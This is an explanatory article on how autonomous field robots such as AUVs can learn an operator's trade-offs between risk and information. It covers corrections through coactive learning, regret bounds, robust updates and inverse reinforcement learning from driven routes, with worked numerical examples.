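# Learning an Operator's Priorities for Field Robots That Plan on Their Own

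## How a robot can carry a person's priorities

Field robots work in places such as lakes, oceans and rough country, and many of them choose their own routes. A typical example is the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), an untethered robot that scientists send out to map the seabed or measure the water. The robot is meant to follow the wishes of its operator, who usually wants several things at once, such as plenty of data and a vehicle that comes back. More of one often means less of the other. To plan a route as the operator would, the robot needs that trade-off in a form a computer can use, but most operators have never written it down. Researchers therefore try to learn it, as a short list of numbers, from what operators do.

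The missions of Ran, a seven-metre AUV belonging to the University of Gothenburg, show what an operator can gain and lose. In 2022 Ran spent 27 days under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, covered more than 1,000 kilometres and brought back the first detailed maps of the underside of a glacier, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. In January 2024 it dived under the nearby Thwaites Glacier and never reached its rendezvous point. Ran had no continuous contact with the ship while it was under the ice, which is 200 to 500 metres thick there, so the team programmed each route in advance. According to the university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, the team made the dives harder in stages, starting near the seabed outside the ice and only later going close to the ice.

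The project's leader, Anna Wåhlin, called the data unique in the world and the loss "a likely end for Ran", and preferred that end to a vehicle gathering dust in a garage. Her judgement about information and risk is clear, but a route planner could not use it to decide whether another ten kilometres under the ice would justify a one per cent higher chance of losing the vehicle. According to idw, a German science news service, the university is now buying a successor, Ran II, which will have more robust decision support for emergencies, and expects to receive it in winter 2026/2027.

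With a fast link, the operator could answer such questions as they came up, but most AUVs have only an acoustic modem, which sends data as sound. An acoustic modem can have long range or high bandwidth, but not both (Grimaldi, Cernicchiaro and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions*). Optical modems carry more data over short distances but work less well in cloudy water. The low bandwidth and long delays of acoustic links rule out live camera or sonar images, although compression now lets a vehicle send a few selected pictures (Kaeli, *Do AUVs Dream of Electric Eels?*). The alternative is to have people plan every mission closely, but this makes deployments slow and expensive, and makes some impossible because they would need reliable communication, according to the abstract of a talk by the roboticist Geoff Hollinger (Robohub, 2018, *Geoff Hollinger*).

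Kaeli also points out that the robot cannot determine what its data mean to people. An AUV can sort its seabed photographs into "Class 1" and "Class 2", but a person has to recognize that one class is rocky ground and the other is sand, and know which one the survey is about. The vehicle must already have that knowledge on board to act on it while out of contact.

*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) assumes that the operators, who are scientists, cannot write a formula for what makes an image interesting. If they could, the robot would compute it on board. They can look at an image and say whether it interests them, so the robot learns an approximate formula from their answers.

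*Learned Parameter Selection for Robotic Information Gathering* (2023) reports a related difficulty with informative path planning, in which a robot chooses where to take measurements to build the best map it can. The planner's settings are "abstract, difficult to explain to non-technical users", yet the right ones can more than double the information gathered in some scenarios. In the study's tests, settings chosen by experts raised the robot's total reward by 0.3% over a baseline, while settings chosen by a trained program raised it by 3.82%. This suggests that even experts are not especially good at choosing a planner's settings by hand. However, both gains are small, and the evidence is indirect because the settings control the search algorithm and don't represent the operator's priorities.

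### Two meanings of shared autonomy

Roboticists often call the division of a task between a person and a robot "shared autonomy". *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022) notes that existing definitions fix the term's meaning only roughly, with some authors stressing the technical side and others the human interaction. Two uses of the term are easy to confuse, and only one of them suits a robot that is out of contact.

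For robot arms and other machines that a person steers directly, shared autonomy usually means blending. The person and the robot's own program each issue a command at the same moment, and the machine carries out a mixture of the two. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, describe this as a common formulation. In the version of Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation*, the robot predicts what the user is trying to do and combines its prediction with the user's input, using an arbitration function α whose value lies between 0 and 1. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, apply a simple form of the idea to a robot arm:

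executed motion = α × (robot's motion) + (1 − α) × (person's motion)

At α = 1 the arm follows its own program, at α = 0 it follows the person, and at α = 0.5 it averages their commands. On the real arm, the controller computed this mixture 15 times a second. Thirteen people tried tasks such as stacking cups. Equal blending succeeded in 64.3% of attempts, compared with 34.5% when the person steered alone and 8.3% when the program ran alone. But the people were giving commands about 45% of the time, over a connection with a delay of around 15 milliseconds, and nobody can steer an AUV under an ice shelf that way.

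The other meaning is a division of labour in which the person supplies the goals and the robot plans alone. Somers and Hollinger (2015) use the term this way in *Human–robot planning and learning for marine data collection*. Their system learns how a scientist weighs the features of a route, and an AUV can then plan by that weighting "without further human intervention". The scientist's input comes before the dive, so losing the link under water matters little. From here on, shared autonomy means this division of labour.

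Many arrangements fall in between. In simulated missions by Grimaldi and colleagues, an AUV that cannot identify an object may ask a human to classify it or get a closer look from another AUV. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) models cases in which a robot proposes an action and a person evaluates it before the robot acts. These schemes require far less work from the operator than continuous steering, but they need either an operator who can be reached at the moment of decision or a fallback for when nobody answers. That fallback again has to come from priorities the robot already has.

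### Scoring a path

The standard way to give a robot priorities is with a rule that scores paths based on their features. A feature is a number describing a path, such as its length, its collision risk or the water depth summed along it. In Somers and Hollinger's simulations, one map holds a risk value for every location and another holds an information value. A path's two features are the sums of these values along it.

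Every feature has a weight, which is the number that multiplies it. The utility of a path is its score, the sum of its features after each has been multiplied by its weight:

U(path) = w · φ(path) = w₁φ₁(path) + w₂φ₂(path) + …

Here φ(path) is the list of the path's features and w is the list of their weights. Features the operator wants more of get positive weights, and features to avoid get negative ones. Some authors instead minimize a cost, which is the same sum with the sign reversed. The planner is a program that searches for the path with the highest utility. This search involves no further judgment, because the weights and the maps determine which path is best, except when paths tie.

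Suppose an AUV can take one of two paths. Path 1 goes further into a busy harbour and has risk 3 and information 2. Path 2 stays near the entrance and has risk 1 and information 1. Somers and Hollinger set the first pair of weights below, −10 for risk and 30 for information, as the target in their simulations. The second pair belongs to a more cautious operator.

| | Risk | Information | U with weights (−10, 30) | U with weights (−30, 30) |
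|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 3 | 2 | −30 + 60 = **30** | −90 + 60 = −30 |
| Path 2 | 1 | 1 | −10 + 30 = 20 | −30 + 30 = **0** |

With weights (−10, 30), path 1 scores 30 and path 2 scores 20, so the planner takes path 1. With weights (−30, 30), path 1 scores −30 and path 2 scores 0, so it takes path 2. The paths and maps are the same in both cases, so the planner's choice changes only because the operator's priorities do.

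Path 1 offers one more unit of information than path 2 but carries two more units of risk, so the planner chooses it whenever the information weight is more than twice the size of the risk weight. That ratio is 3 for the first operator and 1 for the second, so the planner chooses path 1 only for the first. At a ratio of exactly 2, as with weights (−15, 30), the paths tie at 15 each.

The same arithmetic shows what a robot can learn from a demonstration, which is a path that a person plans or drives and gives to the robot as an example. If the operator demonstrated path 1 when path 2 was also available, and chose well, the operator's ratio is at least 2, but it could be 3 or 30. Choices in other places, where the paths offer different trade-offs, can narrow the range.

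Only the relative size of the weights affects the plan. If someone multiplies every weight by the same positive number, every path's utility grows or shrinks by that factor and the ranking stays as it was. Weights of (−1, 3) give the two paths scores of 3 and 2, and path 1 still wins. With two features whose signs are known, the operator's priorities therefore come down to a single number. Somers and Hollinger's route-refinement formula uses this directly. It looks for the path with the smallest value of

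R(path) + α × D(path)

where R is the expected risk and D is the deviation from the route the scientist first drew. The weight on risk is fixed at 1, and α is the only thing left to learn. (This α has nothing to do with the α in blending. There it sets how much of the motion comes from the person, and here it sets how much deviation counts against risk.)

The ratio between the weights depends on the units, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that the operator cares three times as much about information as about safety. If an engineer doubles every value on the risk map, the paths' risks become 6 and 2, and the risk weight has to change from −10 to −5 to produce the same plans. The weights set how much of one measurement the robot will trade for another, so reusing them on a map with a different scale changes what the robot does.

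### What the model assumes

Learning weights this way rests on two assumptions. One is that the features include what the person cares about. Somers and Hollinger require the features to be rich enough to describe how the human judges a path. If the operator also avoids fishing nets but no map shows them, the planner may go straight through the nets regardless of the weights on risk and information, and the operator's detours will look like mistakes or a preference for something else.

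Features also have to be available in advance, since the planner scores paths the robot has not yet travelled. *Enabling human-robot cooperation in scientific exploration of bandwidth-limited environments* lists what an exploring robot needs: a model that predicts where phenomena will be, a reward model that measures how relevant they are to the mission, and a planner that uses both. Learned weights are a simple kind of reward model. Even with exactly the right weights, a robot will choose badly if a forecast it relies on, such as its risk map, is wrong.

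The other assumption is that a weighted sum describes how the person trades the features against each other, which means the rate of exchange is constant. Going from risk 0 to risk 1 must matter as much to the operator as going from risk 9 to risk 10, and a unit of information must be worth the same on a dangerous path as on a safe one. People may well not think like this. An operator might accept any risk up to 2 and none above it.

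If the example had a third path with risk 2 and information 1.4, the operator with the ceiling would choose it, because path 1 is over the limit and path 2 brings back less information. But no weights that give information any value would make the planner choose it. The other two paths average risk 2 and information 1.5, which is the same risk and slightly more information, so at least one of them always scores higher than the third path.

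The utility has to be a weighted sum of the features, but the features can be anything computable from the path, so an engineer could get round this by adding one that equals 1 if the risk exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. With weights of −1 for risk, 10 for information and −100 for breaking the ceiling, the third path scores 12, path 2 scores 9 and path 1 scores −83. The weighted sum is therefore less restrictive than it first looks, but this approach relies more heavily on the other assumption, because somebody has to know that the operator has a ceiling, and roughly where it lies, before the robot can learn how much it matters.

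## Learning from corrections to the robot's plan

After engineers choose the features, the robot still needs weights for them. It can guess the weights, plan a path and let the operator correct it, because each correction is evidence of what the operator values. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed this approach, called coactive learning, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. They were thinking of search engines and film recommendations, where a user who skips to the third result in effect provides a better ranking. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) had already presented the same algorithm and error bound.

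With a field robot, one round goes like this:

1. The robot receives a map and proposes the path with the highest utility under its current weights w.
2. The operator changes the path into a better one, perhaps by moving a waypoint. A satisfied operator changes nothing, and the weights stay as they are.
3. The robot compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

w ← w + λ[φ(improved) − φ(proposed)]

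The step size λ is a positive number that sets how far one correction moves the weights. If the improved path gathers more information than the proposed one, the information weight goes up. If the improved path is less risky, the risk weight becomes more negative. Shivaswamy and Joachims start with all weights at zero and use λ = 1. Any other fixed λ would then produce the same plans, because it would only multiply every weight by the same number. If the robot instead starts with a guess at the weights, λ affects how quickly corrections outweigh that guess.

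The update needs only a new path that the operator prefers to the old one, not the best possible path. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, a longer journal version, explain that this suits people and machines because a person can tell good options from bad but cannot search through all of them, while a machine can search but lacks the person's standards. The person therefore looks at a handful of alternatives and picks the best. For example, an operator may see at once that a survey route through a harbour cuts too close to the ferry lane, even though nobody can find the best route by eye.

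However, people's corrections sometimes make the result worse. In a web-search study with 16 students, Shivaswamy and Joachims inferred a better ranking from each student's clicks and had human assessors judge the results. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, so roughly one in seven changes in quality was for the worse.

### A worked example

In this example, the operator's true weights for risk and information are (−10, 30), and the robot starts from (−1, 1) with λ = 0.5. The true ratio of the information weight to the risk weight is −3, which the harbour example gave as 3, without the sign. The robot's starting ratio is −1. The operator then corrects the robot's path on two different maps.

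| | Change in risk and information | Change in true utility | Robot's new weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Correction 1 | (+1, +3) | −10 + 90 = +80 | (−0.5, 2.5) | −5 |
| Correction 2 | (−2, −0.5) | +20 − 15 = +5 | (−1.5, 2.25) | −1.5 |

Both corrections raise the operator's true utility, yet the ratio overshoots the true value, reaching −5, and then falls back to −1.5. Like a single demonstration, each correction only limits the operator's ratio. Correction 1 implies a ratio larger in size than 1/3, and correction 2 implies one smaller in size than 4. Any size between these limits remains possible, including the true value of 3 and the robot's original 1. The update changes the ratio without computing this range. The length of its step depends on how much the features changed, regardless of how much the change matters to the operator.

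Correction 1 is also odd because the improved path already scores higher than the proposed one under the robot's starting weights, by −1 + 3 = 2. A planner that searched perfectly would have proposed that path or a better one. The correction can therefore arise only if the planner's search missed a better path, and the update then changes the weights to compensate for that failure.

Field planners sometimes miss good paths. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) address this problem for planners that can find only locally good solutions. Their program records the person's edits one by one and learns from the last version that scores lower than its proposal under the program's current weights.

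### What the regret bound guarantees

With weights that zigzag like this, it is not obvious that the process ever leads to good plans. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that it does, in terms of regret: the utility lost, judged by the operator's true weights, by following the robot's plan instead of the best plan. Over T rounds,

average regret ≤ 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT)

Here w\* is the list of true weights, ‖w\*‖ is its length as a vector, and R is the greatest length that a path's list of features can have. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the quality of the corrections as the share of the possible improvement that each one is supposed to deliver. (It is unrelated to the two earlier uses of α.) If the proposed path scores 60 and the best path 100, a correction with α = 0.25 must reach at least 70. The slack ξ is the shortfall when a correction misses that standard or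 makes the path worse. The learning program doesn't need α or ξ, which appear only in the analysis.

The proof assumes that the operator's utility is a weighted sum of the features, that the features stay within a known size, and that the robot always proposes the best path under its current weights. The operator's path need not be the best one, and the maps can come in any order. Somers and Hollinger, in *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, describe the existing bounds as assuming optimal or locally optimal feedback, which is stricter than this theorem requires. Their own system does not meet the assumption that the robot always proposes the best path, because it uses a greedy planner.

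The proposed path was already the best under the current weights, so the operator's improved path cannot score higher under them. This keeps the weights from growing quickly, and after T updates their length is at most 2R√T. Each correction also increases the product w · w\* by exactly the operator's gain in utility. That product cannot exceed the two lengths multiplied together, so the gains from all T corrections add up to at most 2R‖w\*‖√T. The total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gain must shrink towards zero. If each correction achieves at least a share α of the possible gain, and corrections now gain almost nothing, the proposals must be close to the best.

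This bound may guarantee little after a realistic number of corrections. The largest loss that any one round could produce is 2R‖w\*‖, so without slack the bound is that loss divided by α√T. After 16 perfect corrections (α = 1), the average regret is at most a quarter of the worst-case loss. With α = 0.25, 16 corrections guarantee nothing, and it takes 256 to bring the bound down to a quarter.

Learning is usually faster than this. In simulated web searches by Shivaswamy and Joachims, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raised regret by much less than the tenfold increase the bound allows. They also proved that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general, but their proof introduces a new feature in every round, so it does not rule out faster learning for a robot with two features. With noisy feedback that no weighted sum could fit, regret levelled off above zero, consistent with the slack term in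 the bound.

If the weights change only once every k rounds, as they might when an operator reviews several AUV missions together, the learning term in the bound grows by a factor of √k. The theorem bounds regret but not the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, so a robot can plan well on every map so far with inaccurate weights.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) treats coactive learning as one case of a more general method for learning from corrections. The general method's bound is too weak to be useful here, and the paper recovers the √T growth in total regret only by returning to the weighted sum and the original proof.

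### Corrections to robot arms

A group at Cornell University used corrections to teach robot arms how to carry things before anyone tried this on an AUV. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account of this work, which the group began publishing in 2013. An arm can move a knife past a person in many ways without hitting anything, but most people would object to some of them. Fixing one bad point in a proposed movement is much easier than demonstrating the ideal movement, which requires the person to specify the position of every joint over time.

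Users could correct the robot by looking through its ranked proposals on a touch screen and clicking on the first one that was better than the top-ranked one. With the Baxter robot, they could also take hold of the arm, which then became almost weightless, and push one waypoint to a better position. The PR2 robot did not allow this, so users dragged the waypoint on a screen instead. They viewed the proposals in a simulator before the robot moved, since early ones could be far from what they wanted.

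Jain and colleagues tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery-checkout tasks. They had experts rate 2,100 household movements and 1,300 checkout movements from 1 to 5, and used the ratings only to check whether the learned weights ranked the highly rated movements first. A robot that began a new task with weights from earlier tasks performed better at first, but one that started from nothing caught up as feedback accumulated. Planners with hand-written preferences did poorly. Some rules, such as keeping a glass upright, were easy to write, but others, such as not moving heavy objects over fragile ones, were not.

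The most useful comparison was with an algorithm that treated every correction as the best possible movement. It performed much worse, even though it received the same corrections and Jain and colleagues chose one of its settings with hindsight. Its training examples came to contradict one another, because a correction that improved on one proposal could still be worse than another proposal. This supports the central idea of coactive learning, which is to treat a correction only as a comparison between two paths.

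### When a correction is wrong

The arms had many features and could learn from many corrections, but when there are only a few corrections, one mistake can do a lot of damage. In the worked example, the operator might next make a correction of (+2, +0.5), accepting two more units of risk for half a unit more information. This lowers the operator's true utility by 5. The correction is the reverse of correction 2, so the weights return to (−0.5, 2.5) and the ratio goes from −1.5 back to −5. The robot has no access to the true utilities, so it can't tell that this loss is small compared with the gain of 80 from correction 1.

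One might hope to do better by choosing the step size more cleverly. Goetschalckx and colleagues compared the basic update, with λ = 1, to several variants. A passive-aggressive update makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the improved path's score above the proposed path's by a set margin, which was 1 in their tests. Writing Δ for the change in features, its step size is

λ = (1 − w · Δ) / ‖Δ‖²

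This guarantees that the robot's new weights agree with the latest correction, which is undesirable when the correction is a mistake. For the mistaken correction above, the step is about 0.68 and the ratio changes from −1.5 to −17.6.

A cost-sensitive update uses the number of edits the person made as the step size, on the assumption that a path that needed ten edits was further from what the person wanted than a path that needed one. Goetschalckx and colleagues proved bounds on the average number of edits, not on regret. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for the basic update. For the cost-sensitive update, it shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so there is a fixed limit on the total number of edits the person ever has to make. That holds when the person judges without error and ignores improvements below some minimum size.

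In their experiments a program played the expert. The tasks included choosing among the 5,040 shortest paths between opposite corners of a seven-dimensional cube, and planning tours of 20 or 40 points. To create noise, they gave the expert one or more features that the learning program could not access, much like an operator who avoids fishing nets that aren't on any map. The passive-aggressive updates did worst overall. The cost-sensitive update was usually the best under noise, but when the first few problems needed many edits, it made huge early steps that later corrections took a long time to undo. In a document-ranking test, capping the expert's effort at between 5 and 15 edits largely fixed this.

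Corrections can also mislead a robot that has already learned well. If its weights are right and its planner is exact, every proposal is already the best path, so any change that matters to the operator makes the path worse, and only mistaken corrections move the weights. In *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013), Raman and colleagues showed that earlier algorithms can become unstable when feedback is noisy or biased. They proposed showing people slightly altered results instead of the best ones. This gives people something to fix, so correct feedback keeps arriving and counteracts the errors. They proved a regret bound for the method and found that it substantially outperformed existing algorithms, including in a study with users of a live search engine.

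Somers and Hollinger reasoned that their greedy planner would introduce some of this imperfection by itself. To protect against bad corrections, their program keeps every past estimate of each weight and makes a histogram of them. It fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the histogram and uses the centre as the new weight. When there are too few values for a reliable fit, it uses their median.

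In the worked example, the robot has held four estimates, including its starting guess. Their medians are −0.75 for risk and 2.375 for information, a ratio of about −3.2. Before the mistake, the medians gave −2.25, so the bad correction shifts the ratio by about 0.9 instead of 3.5. The result is close to −3 by luck, and it is fragile with so few estimates. Without the starting guess, the medians would give −5 again. With more corrections, a single bad one has less effect. Somers and Hollinger describe the method as excluding outliers, but a bell curve fitted in the usual way is centred on the plain average, which only dilutes outliers and resists them less well than the median does.

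### Testing the histogram method

To test whether the method could recover known weights, Somers and Hollinger chose the weights themselves. For each round, a computer generated a map of risk and a map of information, each made of smooth random hills, and combined them into one utility map with weights of −10 and 30. The planner found the peaks of a map built with its own learned weights and joined them by a short route. A person who could see only the combined utility map moved one point of that route to improve it. The program calculated how the change affected risk and information and updated the learned weights.

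They ran 20 trials with the basic update and 20 with the histogram method, each with 16 corrections. The histogram method's estimates accumulated error more slowly and moved towards the target more smoothly. In one trial with the basic update, the estimate followed the target fairly well until a poor correction moved it away. Somers and Hollinger conclude that their method learns the weights reliably in 10 to 15 corrections. The person moved exactly one point on every map, so a cost-sensitive step size would always have been 1, and this test could not have shown any benefit from it.

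They call the accumulated error "regret", but they measured the distance between the estimated and target weights, not lost utility. The two can differ a good deal. For example, weights of (−1, 3) would count as a large error but lose no utility. Whether a small error in the ratio changes the route depends on the map.

The person's mistakes were real, and Somers and Hollinger later suggested that they arose because people look at the corner points of a route and neglect the stretches between. But the person never had to weigh risk against information, as someone correcting a plan usually must, because the utility map already combined the two. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the program can recover imposed weights from imperfect edits. It doesn't show whether a scientist looking at separate maps would make the trade-off consistently, or whether a weighted sum would describe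 it. Somers and Hollinger did teach the program their own preferences in field trials on a lake, but they left tests with a range of experts to future work.

### When the operator's priorities change

The histogram method treats a correction that disagrees with earlier ones as a probable mistake, but sometimes the operator has changed their mind. In *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization*, Shi, Liu and colleagues build on studies showing that field scientists revise their priorities as data come in. A geologist may first want an even map of soil moisture and strength, and later care more about testing a hypothesis that links the two. Because such shifts tend to be small and the old weights reflect a good deal of expertise, their method changes the weights as little as possible.

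It works on a team of robots, each with a set of candidate paths. The team's utility is a weighted sum of several measures, and each measure has diminishing returns: a robot adds less to a large team than it would to a small one. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. A greedy planner assigns paths one at a time, always taking the path that adds the most. When the supervisor suggests a different path for some of the robots, the program solves the planning problem backwards:

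find the ŵ closest to w for which the greedy planner picks exactly the suggested paths

This is easy if the order of the picks is known. At each step, the suggested path must add at least as much utility as every alternative, which gives a set of simple inequalities in the weights. But a supervisor names a set of paths without specifying the order in which an algorithm should pick them, and eight robots allow 40,320 orders. Shi and colleagues therefore build the order one robot at a time and abandon any partial sequence that cannot lead to a smaller change than the best found so far. In their tests, a standard solver that handled all the orders at once became impractical beyond seven robots.

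For one robot with two paths, the calculation reduces to a passive-aggressive update with a margin of zero. Starting from weights of (−1.5, 2.25), a suggestion of (+2, +0.5) would move the ratio to −4, where the two paths tie. This is a smaller change than moving it to −17.6, but the method still treats the suggestion as fully correct. That is reasonable when a supervisor has new information but harmful when they have misjudged the map.

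There may also be no weights that justify a suggestion, as with the path with risk 2 and information 1.4 in the earlier example of an operator with a risk ceiling. The problem then has no solution. For this case, Shi and colleagues offer a looser version of the problem, which looks for weights that stay near the old ones and produce plans close to the suggestion. This version also handles several suggestions with different levels of confidence.

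In simulation, the method brought the robots' paths much closer to the supervisor's preferred ones than simple trial-and-error adjustments of the weights did. The supervisor was also simulated, with preferences designed to fit the weighted sum, so the tests do not show how well the method would work with a real person's suggestions. The method also needs a supervisor who can reach the robots during the mission. For an AUV, that would mean waiting until it surfaces.

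### Learning from interventions without weights

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, also learn from a person who steps in, but their program learns a policy instead of weights. A policy is a rule that turns the current situation directly into an action, such as steering or braking. In a driving simulator, the screen shows where the car would go over the next ten steps, about one second, if it continued its current action. A person who sees a crash coming takes over with a game controller.

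Most earlier methods apply the correction from such a takeover only to the moment it happens. Cai and colleagues also apply it to the next few positions on the predicted path, assuming the person would prefer the same correction there. The car thus learns what to do in dangerous positions it never reached. Extending the correction too far is risky, because the right action three steps from an obstacle may be wrong at six. In the driving tests, extending it four steps worked best.

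After 10,000 training steps with a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method and 95% for the human driver. The person was in control for 29% of the training steps, less than with any competing method that relied on takeovers, and the session took 12 minutes. All the experiments ran in simulation, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the person always knows and makes the right correction.

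The method is poorly suited to an AUV out of contact because nobody can watch it second by second, though an operator could train the policy in a simulator before the dive. A policy also gives the operator no explicit trade-off to adjust. An operator who wants a more cautious survey can change weights of (−10, 30) to (−30, 30) and plan again, but would have to supervise more training to change a policy.

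## Learning from routes that people have driven

Corrections only work if the robot already proposes plans and an operator has time to review them. A person driving across rough country provides evidence without that extra effort, because at every point the driver chooses one piece of ground over the ground beside it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from these choices a utility or cost under which the driver's behaviour is close to optimal.

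For off-road vehicles, the result is usually a cost map, a grid of the terrain in which each cell holds the cost of crossing it. A path's cost is the sum of its cells' costs. If each cell's cost is a weighted sum of features, such as slope or vegetation, then the path's cost is the same weighted sum applied to the feature totals along the path. This is the utility from the earlier sections with the sign reversed. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) points out that engineers often set such costs by hand and then watched the robot to check their guesses. They usually knew what the robot should do, but found it much harder to write costs that produced that behavior.

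### Matching the driver's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making the robot's feature totals match the person's. If a driver averages a certain amount of risk and a certain amount of information per trip, the robot should average the same. For any weights w, the difference in utility between the two is

|w · φ(robot) − w · φ(person)| = |w · [φ(robot) − φ(person)]| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(robot) − φ(person)‖

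where φ now stands for average totals over many trips. If the totals are equal, the right-hand side is zero whatever w is. The robot then does exactly as well as the person by the person's own standards, even though nobody knows what those standards are.

For the same reason, matching totals cannot reveal the weights. Suppose an operator takes each of the two harbour paths (risk 3 with information 2, and risk 1 with information 1) on half of all trips, for an average risk of 2 and average information of 1.5. A robot that chooses between the paths by coin toss matches these totals. Operator and robot both average a utility of 25 if the weights are (−10, 30) and −15 if they are (−30, 30), so the totals fit either set of weights equally well. A robot that matches the totals also repeats the operator's mistakes. If the weights are (−10, 30), a planner that knew them would always take path 1 and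 score 30 instead of 25.

The algorithm approaches the person's totals step by step:

1. Start with any plan and record its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, up to a fixed length, under which the person's totals beat those of every earlier plan by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best plan under these weights and record its totals too.
4. Repeat until the margin is negligible.

At the end, at least one of the plans is almost as good as the person's behaviour under the true weights. An engineer can inspect the plans and choose one, or the robot can choose among them at random, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the person's. Abbeel and Ng proved an upper limit on the number of rounds, which depends on the number of features and the accuracy required.

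Researchers tested the method in a simulator of motorway driving. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a careful one and one that hit as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the algorithm reproduced all five. In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned weights were about 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. Taken literally, these weights mean that the driver disliked the right lane almost twice as much as the left, but the style included no preference between those two lanes. The car still drove correctly because it never left the middle lane.

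### Making the driver's route the cheapest

A planner that matches the totals in one place may not match them in another, where the paths offer different combinations of features. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn from routes on several maps and then plan on new ones, so they looked for costs that would make each demonstrated route the lowest-cost route on its map.

Suppose the person's route crosses cell j pⱼ times, the robot's cheapest route crosses it rⱼ times, and the cell costs Cⱼ. The person's route then costs more than the robot's by

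gap = Σⱼ (pⱼ − rⱼ) × Cⱼ

The gap cannot be negative, because the robot's route is the cheapest there is. If it is zero, the current costs explain the person's choice. Otherwise, the learning program should change the costs so that the gap shrinks. Raising Cⱼ by one unit changes the gap by pⱼ − rⱼ, so the program moves each cost the opposite way, with a step size λ as before:

Cⱼ ← Cⱼ + λ(rⱼ − pⱼ)

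The penalty for crossing a cell rises if only the robot crosses it and falls if only the person does. It stays the same if both cross the cell equally often or if neither crosses it.

Changing single cells would teach the robot only about that piece of ground. The program therefore changes the weights from which it computes the costs, so a lesson about one patch of grass applies to all grass. With the signs turned round to give utilities, the update becomes

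w ← w + λ[φ(person) − φ(robot)]

which is the update for corrections from the previous section. The difference lies in how the program interprets the person's route. Coactive learning assumes only that it is better than the robot's proposal, while maximum-margin planning treats it as better than every other route. That is a reasonable assumption for a route someone has driven with care, but the experiments with robot arms showed how badly it can work for small corrections.

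In a small example, a driver goes around a meadow on 12 cells of road, and the robot plans a route straight across it on 8 cells of grass. Road and grass cells both start with a cost of 1, and λ is 0.025.

| Updates | Road cell | Grass cell | Driver's route | Route across the grass | Grass ÷ road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 3.5 |
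| 3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 16.0 |

After one update, the driver's route has the lower cost. The gap alone doesn't determine when to stop updating, and setting every cost to zero would make all routes tie for the lowest cost. Ratliff and colleagues rule this out by requiring the driver's route to have a lower cost than the other route by a margin, which grows with the number of cells on the other route that the driver avoided. Here the margin is 8, so the updates continue until the third one. A penalty on large weights, which the table leaves out, keeps the costs from growing more than necessary.

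The driver's choice shows only that a grass cell costs at least 1.5 times as much as a road cell. The ratio of 16 comes from the margin and the step size, and it could send the robot on unreasonably long detours elsewhere. Routes on other maps would narrow down the ratio, as with the harbour paths.

Ratliff and colleagues showed that the method can learn different priorities from the same satellite image. They gave the program one example route that followed a road and, separately, one that kept to the trees. From each example it produced a cost map for ground it had not seen, and the routes planned on the two maps followed the road or stayed among the trees, as in the example. On laser-scan data collected by helicopter, they also compared the method with two alternatives. The first, a program that predicted the driver's next move, was right about 70% to 85% of the time, but its complete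 paths matched the driven ones poorly. In the second, a person labelled regions directly as low, medium or high cost, and the resulting maps looked right but led to clearly worse routes.

In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) extended the method so that the program also builds new features as it learns. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) applied imitation learning to outdoor navigation from overhead data, and lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) present their paper as part of the same line of work.

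### Allowing for imperfect drivers

Drivers cut corners and miss good routes, so no costs may exist that make all their routes the cheapest. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for driving data that is "inherently noisy and imperfect". It assumes that people usually take cheap paths but sometimes take expensive ones:

P(path) = exp(−cost(path)) / Z

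Here Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path that costs one unit less is about 2.7 times as likely, and paths with equal costs are equally likely. The program looks for costs that make the person's actual routes as probable as possible. The logarithm of a route's probability is −cost(route) − log Z, and working out how it changes with the cost of a single cell gives

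Cⱼ ← Cⱼ + λ(r̄ⱼ − pⱼ)

This is the previous update, except that r̄ⱼ is the average number of crossings over all paths, weighted by probability, instead of the number on the lowest-cost path. If the costs are weighted sums of features, learning stops when the model's average feature totals equal the person's, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition again. Many mixtures of paths can satisfy that condition, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the totals.

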